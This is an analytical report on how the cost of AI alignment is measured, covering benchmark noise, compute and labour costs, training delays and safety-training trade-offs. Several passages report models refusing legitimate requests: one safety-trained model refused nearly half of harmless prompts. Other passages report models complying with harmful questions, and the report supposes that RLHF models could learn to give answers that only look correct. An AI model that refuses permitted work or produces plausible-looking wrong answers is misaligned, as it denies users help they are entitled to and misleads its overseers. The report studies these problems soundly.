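None of this affects a comparison between an aligned model and its base model, since both have the same number of parameters whether the design is sparse or not. But the two may use different amounts of computation per answer. If the aligned model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning and the base model answers in 300, the aligned model uses about ten times as much. A fair test would give both the same computation budget, or report the extra computation as part of the tax, as Leike proposes.

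## How small a loss the tests could detect

The early studies compared benchmark scores, and even equally good models rarely score exactly the same. On the programming tests that Askell and colleagues used, chance alone could produce a difference of 10 or 20 points. By the simplest calculation, the largest tests in the InstructGPT study could detect a loss as small as one or two points. Allowing for questions that share a passage raises that to about four points.

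### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, and a different set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95 percent of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. For a difference between models A and B, tested independently, the two errors combine:

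SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

HumanEval has 164 problems. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 3.9 points for one model and 5.5 for the difference between two. A difference must therefore be about 11 points, or 18 problems, to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Wang (2025) gets the same figure for the same example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

*QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) describes a much smaller set of 40 programs, each with a bug on a single line. The same calculation gives a margin of 22 points, or about nine programs. Margins are narrower when pass rates are far from 50 percent. At a pass rate of 10 percent, closer to what a small code model could manage in 2021, the margin on HumanEval is 6.5 points.

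A real loss as large as the margin would go unnoticed about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. A real loss would have to be about 15 points on HumanEval or 31 on QuixBugs to be detected four times out of five. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) had warned in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that many language benchmarks were too small for the comparisons researchers made with them. They estimated that only 46 percent of the reported improvements they examined came from tests with an adequate chance of detecting them.

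### Pairing and repeated attempts

These margins treat the two runs as independent, but Askell and colleagues gave the same problems to the model with and without the prompt. Both versions tend to solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones, so an unusually easy set raises both scores and affects the difference much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired comparison:

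SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual problems. If ρ is 0.5, the HumanEval margin falls from 11 points to just under 8.

Repeated attempts reduce the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Chen and colleagues show a HumanEval problem that their 12-billion-parameter Codex solves 17 percent of the time. A single attempt gives a score of 0 or 1, while their 200 attempts put the pass rate within about 5 points. Miller calculates that if the problems' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, four attempts at each problem halve the variance of the total score. In that case, more attempts can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of problems.

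Wang finds that pairing and repeated attempts together make differences of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval detectable. The reliability of the bonus that Askell and colleagues reported for their large models therefore depends heavily on how many attempts they drew. They report the temperature for the programming tests, but neither the number of attempts nor error bars. The two largest models improved on both benchmarks, which makes luck alone less likely, but QuixBugs has only 40 problems and adds little evidence on its own. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on a mathematics test of the same size and found that changing only the random seed moved accuracy by up to 13 points.

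Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, under the fairly favourable assumptions that scores are paired with a correlation of 0.5 and that there is no randomness in the answers. Because the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting a 1-point loss would take about 8,700.

### Which InstructGPT results exceed the noise

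Several of the InstructGPT benchmarks are that large. The table applies the unpaired formula to the few-shot scores of the 175 billion parameter models. The margin is the smallest difference from GPT-3 that would be statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level. SST is the film review test, and WSC is the test of pronoun reference.

| Benchmark | Questions | Margin | Tax, PPO | Tax, PPO-ptx |
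|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 11,873 | 1.2 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| QuAC | 7,306 | 1.6 | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| SST | 872 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 277 | 7.8 | −9.7 | −15.1 |
| WSC | 104 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

The margins for SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC are too narrow, because these tests ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all its questions wrong, so the questions aren't independent. The version of DROP that Miller describes has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and allowing for this tripled the standard error. Tripling the margin in the table gives about 4 points. Plain PPO's loss on DROP is still clear, but the 1.9-point loss under PPO-ptx could be chance. (Pairing would narrow the margin again, by an amount that only question-by-question results can show.)

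The translation losses, 3.2 BLEU points for PPO-ptx and 13.4 for plain PPO, are probably real too. The test has 1,500 sentence pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues give no error bars for it because their scoring software did not report them. But Card and colleagues estimate that 2,000 sentences give about a 75 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point.

On the small tests, plain PPO's gain on RTE and its loss on WSC only just exceed their margins. If nothing had changed and the 14 comparisons in the table were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The RTE gain is more believable than the WSC loss, because plain PPO gained even more on RTE without worked examples. The WSC loss is 15 questions, and it shrinks to 6 without worked examples. Card and colleagues also point out that a significant result from a small test tends to exaggerate the true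 effect.

### Variation between training runs

Error bars based on the number of questions leave out how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again in the same way but with a different random seed. The seed sets things such as the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the seed, in which the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five fine-tuning runs on RTE, or a standard deviation of about 4 points.

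These figures come from other models and training methods, so they can't be added to the InstructGPT margins, but they suggest caution about a 2-point difference between single models. Ouyang and colleagues used three seeds when they tested longer training on the 1.3 billion parameter model. They kept the versions with the highest human ratings as their final models, and another version with similar ratings might have had different benchmark scores.

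Training a large model several times just to measure noise takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run.

### Variation between prompts

Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from using only one prompt format. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied tests in which a language model judges the answers. Ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small because they left out variation from sources such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. The early benchmarks didn't use model judges, but prompt format still affected scores, as in the Lambada results.

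Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models before and after post-training, the instruction and preference training that follows pretraining. Their benchmark has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, and one sentence in each pair has an error of grammatical agreement. For Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the tax was 9.5 points when they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and 2.1 points when they asked the model which sentence was correct. The standard error of each score was at most half a point, so this 7.4-point difference between methods was much larger than the sampling error.

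### Tuning on the tests that show the recovery

Ouyang and colleagues tested values of γ, the strength of the pretraining term, on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the reported recovery may look better than it is.

The chosen setting of γ may have scored best partly by luck. If five settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.4 points, the best of the five will beat their average by about half a point. This would mostly affect the 1.3 billion parameter model, on which the team ran the search. A setting chosen to repair scores on two tests also may not suit other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others.

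Tuning probably did not create the recovery, judging by a rough check against the remaining tests. With worked examples, the largest PPO-ptx model recovered all of plain PPO's loss on SQuADv2, 74 percent of it on DROP, 76 percent on translation, and more than the whole loss on HellaSwag. It also recovered the full loss on QuAC, but that check is less independent because the reward model started from a model fine-tuned on several public datasets, including QuAC and DROP. The team found similar results with other starting points. Tuning could still have left losses on abilities that none of the benchmarks covered.

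### Net and gross change

Even a perfectly precise tax is a net figure. It equals the share of questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, minus the share that it used to get wrong and now gets right:

tax = lost − gained

Chen and Jumelet used sentence probabilities to count the items that Gemma 4 31B lost and gained in post-training. The model went from right to wrong on 14.5 percent of the items and from wrong to right on 2.9 percent, for a net loss of 11.6 points. It was right before and after on 78.2 percent, and wrong before and after on 4.5 percent. The 9.5-point tax is lower because it weights every language equally, while this count gives more weight to languages with more items. In one lost pair, the base model preferred "Many details remain to be worked out" and the post-trained model preferred "remains".

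Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families tested, by ratios from 1.4:1 to 5:1. Qwen 3.5 had the lowest ratio, and its average score fell by only 1 point. At that ratio, a net loss of 1 point means losing 3.5 percent of the items and gaining 2.5 percent, so 6 percent of the answers changed, six times the net loss.

Most of the lost items were ones the base model had been less sure about. But the study covers only grammatical agreement, and Chen and Jumelet put the sentences in a chat format only for the post-trained models, so some of the changes may come from the format.

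A model could have a small tax even if it lost most of one ability. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of which require comparing numbers. The base model gets 180 of these right and 520 of the others, for a score of 70 percent. After alignment, the model gets only 30 of the number questions right but 668 of the others. It has almost lost the ability to compare numbers, but its score is 69.8 percent, a tax of only 0.2 points. The tax would be the same if the aligned model had missed 12 questions that the base model got right and answered 10 that the base model missed.

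The near-zero tax on few-shot SQuADv2 could hide a loss. A model that got better at recognising when a passage doesn't contain the answer, but worse at finding answers that are there, might have the same average as before. The InstructGPT paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Counting changed answers can mislead when models answer partly at random. If a model solves a problem half the time both before and after post-training, comparing one attempt from each stage will count the problem as lost a quarter of the time and as gained another quarter. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) deals with this by giving each model 128 attempts at every task and counting a task as lost only if the base model solves it at least once and the post-trained model never does. By this stricter standard, every combination of model and benchmark still showed some lost tasks,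 while large gains appeared mainly for small models on two of the benchmarks.

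## Costs in compute, human labour and delay

Aligning a model also takes compute, labour and time, which benchmark differences don't measure. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Leike also counts staff, contractors and software, and estimates the total cost at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's. The work took about nine months.

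### Training compute

Ouyang and colleagues give their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. These are the figures for 175 billion parameters:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.65% |
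| SFT and PPO-ptx | 64.9 | 1.8% |
| Five SFT runs and two PPO-ptx runs | 144.5 | 4.0% |

The last row is an estimate of the compute used to search for good settings. The team compared five learning rates for SFT at this size and two for PPO-ptx. If it ran each of them to the end, the search more than doubled the compute used. The estimate leaves out the reward model, the plain PPO runs and all the experiments on smaller models, some of which failed. For example, every small-model run without the pretraining term diverged (training broke down) when the learning rate was above about 8 millionths. Ouyang and colleagues write that their data and compute, including experimental runs, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they give no total.

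The pretraining term, which repaired most of the benchmark losses, was expensive. It doubled the training time. It probably also accounts for most of the 60 petaflop/s-days: if each of the 2 million pieces of ordinary text filled the model's limit of about 2,000 tokens, training on them took about 50. (Time rose by less than this suggests because reinforcement learning has to write its answers one token at a time, which is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved.)

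The team used extra compute to recover lost performance, and it chose how much to use. With four pieces of text per answer instead of eight, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. With 32, the model got better human ratings in early experiments, but training took a few times longer. The team settled on eight as a compromise. A team with less compute might have reported a larger performance tax and lower compute use for the same method, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

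Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7 billion parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. At 10 to 40 trillion operations per second per chip, a plausible range for 2020, that is 3 to 13 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining a model of that size on 300 billion tokens takes about 140 petaflop/s-days, so reinforcement learning used between 2 and 9 percent as much compute. That share is probably higher than InstructGPT's, even though the summariser learned only one task.

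### The people

Collecting the comparisons for the summariser took thousands of hours of raters' time, and keeping the quality up took "significant researcher time". Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each hour by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave at least 199,000 pairs before dropping ties, about three times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap a lot and provide less information than the same number of separate judgments.

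The number of demonstrations is also a poor measure of labour. Most of the 12,725 SFT training examples came from prompts the contractors wrote, and the team often made several examples from one instruction by changing which sample answers appeared in the prompt. Answers to the contractors' prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

The InstructGPT paper reports the size of its datasets but not the hours contractors spent producing them or the wages they received. The contractors also had to pass a screening test, learn the instructions and rate the finished models. The compute figures don't include any of this time or the time spent by the paper's 20 authors.

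Leike's estimate in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* comes closest to a full account. He puts the cost at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, a guess he calls "pretty rough", and includes the software for RLHF, hiring and managing contractors, compute and researchers' effort. This is about 3 to 11 times the compute share of 1.8 percent, which suggests that labour cost more than compute. But the two percentages have different denominators, because GPT-3's development cost also included staff and failed runs.

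Leike adds that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. If aligning GPT-3 cost 10 percent of its development budget, the same work would take 1 percent of the budget for a model that cost ten times as much to develop. He expects companies to spend more on aligning larger models anyway, because more is at stake. A percentage from 2021 is therefore of little use for estimating what alignment costs a developer now.

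### Performance, cost and date

Before any of the three studies appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting and strategy, argued in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) for keeping such costs separate. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it is ready sooner or not much later.

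He separates performance, price and delay because their importance depends on the situation. In one of his scenarios, a single AI system improves so fast that whoever builds it first gains control over the future. A project would then lose if its system took 100 days longer to build, even if that system were twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, the economy speeds up over several decades and comes to include billions of AI agents. The most popular designs win, so performance and price decide the outcome and the date hardly matters.

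Leike later divided the alignment tax in a way that looks similar, and Kokotajlo gave him feedback on it. Leike's performance tax is the loss of ability that the early studies measured. His development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, and his time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one.

The two schemes differ on running costs. Kokotajlo counts them under cost, along with the cost of building the system, while Leike includes them only as a way to make up for lost performance. Anthropic's HHH prompt, which multiplies the tokens processed for a short request by about 23, fits Kokotajlo's scheme better because it is expensive to run, even though it takes almost nothing to develop and need not lower any score.

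Sources also measure the delay from different starting points. Leike counts from the pretrained model, which gives about nine months for GPT-3. The steps had to happen in sequence, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluation. OpenAI could not collect suitable prompts at first, because customers rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3. Contractors had to write some so that the team could train a first model that customers would give instructions to.

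Leike says that once OpenAI could reuse its data and code, it could produce a fairly good model within three months. He warns against extrapolating from this, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, which will again take time to build.

### Pricing a loss in extra computation

Leike suggests converting a performance tax into a monetary cost by measuring how much more computation the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the baseline's performance. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. Parameter equivalents instead express the loss as a reduction in model size.

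One way to spend extra computation is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to keep up, it writes twice as many answers, and the tax is 100 percent. If it needs N answers on a share f of tasks and one answer on the rest, the tax is

T = f × (N − 1)

Leike's second example has a slip in it. A model needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks, and he multiplies 4 by 10 percent to get a tax of 40 percent. But the model would have written one of those four answers anyway. It writes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task on average, so the extra computation is 30 percent. By his method of counting, best-of-2 on every task would be a tax of 200 percent. (The 40 percent would be right if the model wrote one answer to everything, threw away the bad tenth and wrote four new ones for each of those tasks.)

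Scoring the answers also takes compute. If a 6 billion parameter reward model scores every answer from a 175 billion parameter model, it adds about 3 percent to the compute for each answer, which raises the tax for best-of-2 from 100 to about 107 percent.

The compute, labour and time needed to make up for a given loss in performance depend on how easily the developer can spot a bad answer. Suppose a base model solves 50 percent of a set of equally hard problems and the aligned model solves 40 percent. Each new attempt by the aligned model then has a 40 percent chance of success.

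If a program can check each answer immediately, the developer retries only failures. Retrying 25 problems in every 100 recovers the missing 10, since 25 × 0.4 = 10, so the tax is 25 percent. If the developer has to request both answers in advance and check them afterwards, some second attempts go to problems the model had already solved. Recovering the 10 then takes second attempts at about 42 problems in every 100, a tax of 42 percent. If the missing 10 are all problems of one kind that the aligned model can no longer solve, more attempts will not recover them.

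For tasks that no program can check, the result of best-of-N sampling depends on the scorer. Stiennon and colleagues chose the best of N summaries using either their reward models or ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. A developer with a poor scorer might therefore conclude that a loss could not be fixed when a better scorer would have fixed it.

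None of the three early studies expressed its losses this way, and the published scores don't contain enough information to do so afterwards. On the benchmarks where InstructGPT generated its own answers, the team set the temperature to 0, so a second attempt would have given the same answer as the first.

The method can also measure an alignment bonus as the extra computation the base model would need to match the aligned model. Leike thinks most of OpenAI's customers would probably still have preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size even if OpenAI had spent a lot of extra computation on the base models' answers. He notes that the human ratings don't account for content restrictions, which add to the tax whenever a model refuses a legitimate request.

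If alignment makes a model take more compute to run, the extra compute grows with use, so for a widely used model even a small increase could exceed the compute used for alignment training. The PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the same compute would generate about 15 billion tokens from a model of InstructGPT's size. With a 30 percent tax on running the model, the extra compute would exceed that of the training run after about 50 billion tokens.

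### A delay that a developer accepted

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, he says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work has not gone well enough by January.

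OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

Anthropic's delay falls outside Leike's definition of a time-to-deployment tax because it comes before there is a pretrained model to align, but it clearly affects what Kokotajlo calls date-competitiveness. Part of the delay is arguably not an alignment tax, because the stated reason for it was to protect the model's weights from theft, and an unaligned model needs that protection too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, Anthropic gave that reason in its October filing for investors, where it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month".

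Alignment also requires labour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

Estimates of how much the delay matters differ widely. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead modelled how far the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

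These figures are compatible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have followed the training run still happens on time. The company could lose weeks of sales of a better product while the technology as a whole is delayed by days.

The length of a pause is also a poor guide to its effect in other cases. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable. If the company did this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

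### What a benchmark shows of a delay

Suppose Anthropic's current model scores 70 on some benchmark and the next one will score 80. Starting the new model six weeks late leaves customers with the weaker one for that much longer, which hurts both them and the company. But the new model still scores 80 once it is released, so the tax, M(baseline) − M(aligned), is 0. If six weeks of further research raised the score to 81, the delay would look like a bonus.

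The formula does not measure delay because it does not account for time. The right baseline is the same model finished six weeks earlier, which nobody will train. A comparison with rival models on sale on the release day would capture some of the effect of the delay, but would mix it with the effects of every other difference between the companies.

The InstructGPT comparisons have the same gap. They compare the aligned model with the GPT-3 model it came from, but a rival with no interest in alignment could have spent those nine months building a better base model. At the rate of progress Xiao and colleagues measured for later models, nine months of progress is equivalent to making a model 6 to 7 times larger. Progress in 2021 may well have been slower, but half as many doublings would still give a factor of about 2.6.

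Share prices are no better as a measure in this case, even though they have dates. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Investors could have known about the delay for a month by then, and Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

The delay is also hard to verify. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a benchmark score, but checking a delay requires knowing the company's planned and actual dates. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

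## Whether these measures could detect costs that matter for transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. The alignment tax that matters most for such a system is a lasting disadvantage in long autonomous work, research or strategy, large enough that developers choose the unaligned version. The measurements of 2020 to 2022 could have shown that an alignment method ruined basic skills, and they mostly showed that it didn't, but they could show very little about this kind of disadvantage.

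OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey in which the company's researchers said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. An alignment method that made a developer's agents useless for research would already cause a loss of roughly that size.

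A disadvantage in research can also grow over time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Suppose an unaligned system doubles one developer's pace of research and an aligned system multiplies another's by 1.8. After a year, the first developer has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and the second has made 21.6 months' worth. The gap grows by 2.4 months each year, and faster if better systems speed up research further.

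### Short answers and long tasks

The early tests measured performance on tasks with short outputs, such as a summary, a Python function or a phrase from a passage, which people could judge or check against an answer key. A research project can take weeks and involve hundreds of decisions. An agent can fail at it by picking the wrong problem or losing track of the goal, and neither SQuADv2 nor HumanEval tests for those failures.

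Small losses of reliability can also add up over a long task. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

P = qⁿ

If a model has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each step right, it completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it does so 13 percent of the time. Most of the early tests would have missed this one-point drop per step, but it lowers the completion rate for the whole task by about 23 points. It also cuts the length of task that the model completes half the time from 69 steps to 34.

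This calculation exaggerates the effect on an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, because it assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. The effect is also large mainly for skills that are already reliable. If the success rate per step fell from 70 to 69 percent, the task length the agent could manage would shrink by only about 4 percent.

METR measures something close to this length, in hours instead of steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results. In its usual form, the curve is

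P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) )

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In METR's original results, as Newsroom America reports, this length doubled every four months. The tests behind the latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), include tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

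The doubling time makes it possible to express an alignment tax as a lag in months. If alignment halved a model's horizon, the aligned version would be about four months behind the unaligned one. If it cut the horizon by a quarter, the lag would be about 1.7 months. METR's results do not include this comparison because METR tests public models, most of which their developers have already aligned to some degree. To measure the lag, someone would have to run the same tasks on an unaligned version of the same model.

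Judgment is hard to measure even with METR's tests. In one task that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If every model scores zero, the measured alignment tax is also zero, whatever alignment has done to the models' judgment. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, but that task could still show a difference between two models.

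Performance also varies a lot between kinds of research work. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code for running models. An alignment method could therefore make a model much worse at one kind of research work while barely lowering its average performance.

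The early tests had some value because long tasks depend on the same basic skills as short ones. An agent that can no longer read a passage correctly will not do good research, so plain PPO's large losses on reading comprehension were a useful warning, and their partial recovery was reassuring. A large loss on short tests makes poor performance on long tasks likely, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the model can still plan and judge well.

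### What safety training costs reasoning models and agents

Later studies have applied the same subtraction to harder tasks. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters and started from an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct. The researchers trained s1.1-32B for five passes on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning.

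The reasoning score below is the average accuracy on two mathematics tests and the GPQA science questions. The other column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
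| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points, but this result is less certain because the losses on one of the mathematics tests (3 problems out of 30) and on GPQA were small enough to be due to chance.

The large loss may come from the form of the DirectRefusal examples. Their reasoning is short and always the same, so the model may have learned to think less about everything. If so, it might still solve the problems if made to think longer, and the tax would partly reflect a failure to elicit abilities the model still has, as with InstructGPT's losses without worked examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", but they tested only supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, with no reasoning problems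 mixed in.

Mixing them in makes a big difference. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts together with mathematics, programming and other tasks. They also corrected each update when the two goals conflicted. If g_s is the direction in which the safety tasks would change the parameters and g_r the direction for the reasoning tasks, the corrected safety direction is

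g̃_s = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] g_r

The formula changes the safety update only when it conflicts with the reasoning direction, meaning that their dot product is negative. It then removes the part of the update that works against reasoning. For example, if the safety update g_s is (3, −1) and the reasoning direction g_r is (0, 2), the corrected update is (3, 0).

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of five benchmarks fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average rose from 73.4 to 73.8. These results are the best evidence that the losses reported in *Safety Tax* are not inevitable.

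The benchmark average also misses refusals of harmless requests. The team gave the models harmless prompts of a kind that safety-trained models often refuse. The original 7 billion parameter model refused 4.7 percent of them. After safety training without harmless examples, it refused 47.7 percent, and with such examples added, it refused 22.3 percent. The main benchmark results appear to come from the version that refused almost half, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's. The 0.7-point tax therefore excludes refusals that a customer with a legitimate question about poisons or computer security would notice.

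The evidence on agents is more encouraging. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after ordinary tasks that require software tools. The models' safety rates were 9 to 52 percentage points higher after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by having it complete routine tasks first. Like the HHH prompt, this warm-up changes the model's input but not its parameters.

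The warm-up preserved the agents' abilities on two tool-use benchmarks, including the multi-turn part of BFCL, which has 200 tasks that each need several actions in sequence. But the agents became less capable when the team replaced their own responses in the warm-up with other text, so how much a safety measure reduces capability can depend on how the developer carries it out.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that does change the model's parameters. Its agents learned in a simulated environment with tools to resist both harmful users and malicious text returned by a tool. They completed harmless tasks as well as before or better.

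*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that remedies for the safety tax generally left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions another remedy, which is to freeze, during safety training, the parameters most important to reasoning. With the more successful methods, the developer can test for the ability it wants to keep. The correction in *SAVeR²* needs a reward for reasoning to compute g_r, and that reward is easy to define for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Nobody has a comparable reward for choosing a good research direction, so the same correction can't yet protect that ability.

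### A rival would tune its model too

Comparing an aligned model with a raw base model makes alignment look cheap, because no serious competitor would sell the base model. A developer with no interest in safety would still train its model to follow instructions and write useful answers. The relevant measurement is then

tax = M(model tuned only for usefulness) − M(aligned model)

Suppose a base model scores 40, a version tuned only for usefulness scores 75 and an aligned version scores 72. The aligned version shows a bonus of 32 points over the base model, but a tax of 3 points relative to the version tuned only for usefulness. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay that argues for alignment methods that also improve ability, makes this point about RLHF. The commenter expects that the model would become more capable if the raters preferred helpful answers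 and ignored whether they were harmless, because it would refuse less.

InstructGPT was itself close to such a rival, because Ouyang and colleagues let it comply with harmful requests. They call this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about the benefit of tuning for usefulness, but very little about the cost of adding restrictions to a model that is already useful.

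InstructGPT also beat stronger baselines than raw GPT-3. A defender of the early measurements can fairly say that the gain belongs in the calculation, because doing what the user wants is part of alignment as the teams defined it. But the part of alignment that matters for adoption is the part a competitor could leave out, and a competitor would not leave out usefulness.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training an aligned model to be more helpful need not undo its safety. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in which a language model scores each agent for safety and helpfulness. The agents were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. They kept 84 percent of their safety gains, but the second stage raised helpfulness only slightly. The study does not show that the resulting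 agent would perform as well as one that had skipped the safety training.

### Methods for work that people cannot judge

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. They can do this for summaries of Reddit posts, though Anthropic's raters seemed to have trouble telling its two largest models apart even in ordinary conversations. If people had to judge long mathematical arguments or plans for running a company, a model trained on their choices might learn to give answers that only look right. A developer would then need a different alignment method, and no experiment from 2020 to 2022 measured the tax of such a method.

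Ouyang and colleagues describe their approach as iteratively improving the alignment of current systems instead of working abstractly on future ones, and they concede that it does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They reply that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems, including some in which AI systems help people judge a model's work. They cite earlier OpenAI work on summarising whole books, where a person can't easily check a summary without reading the book.

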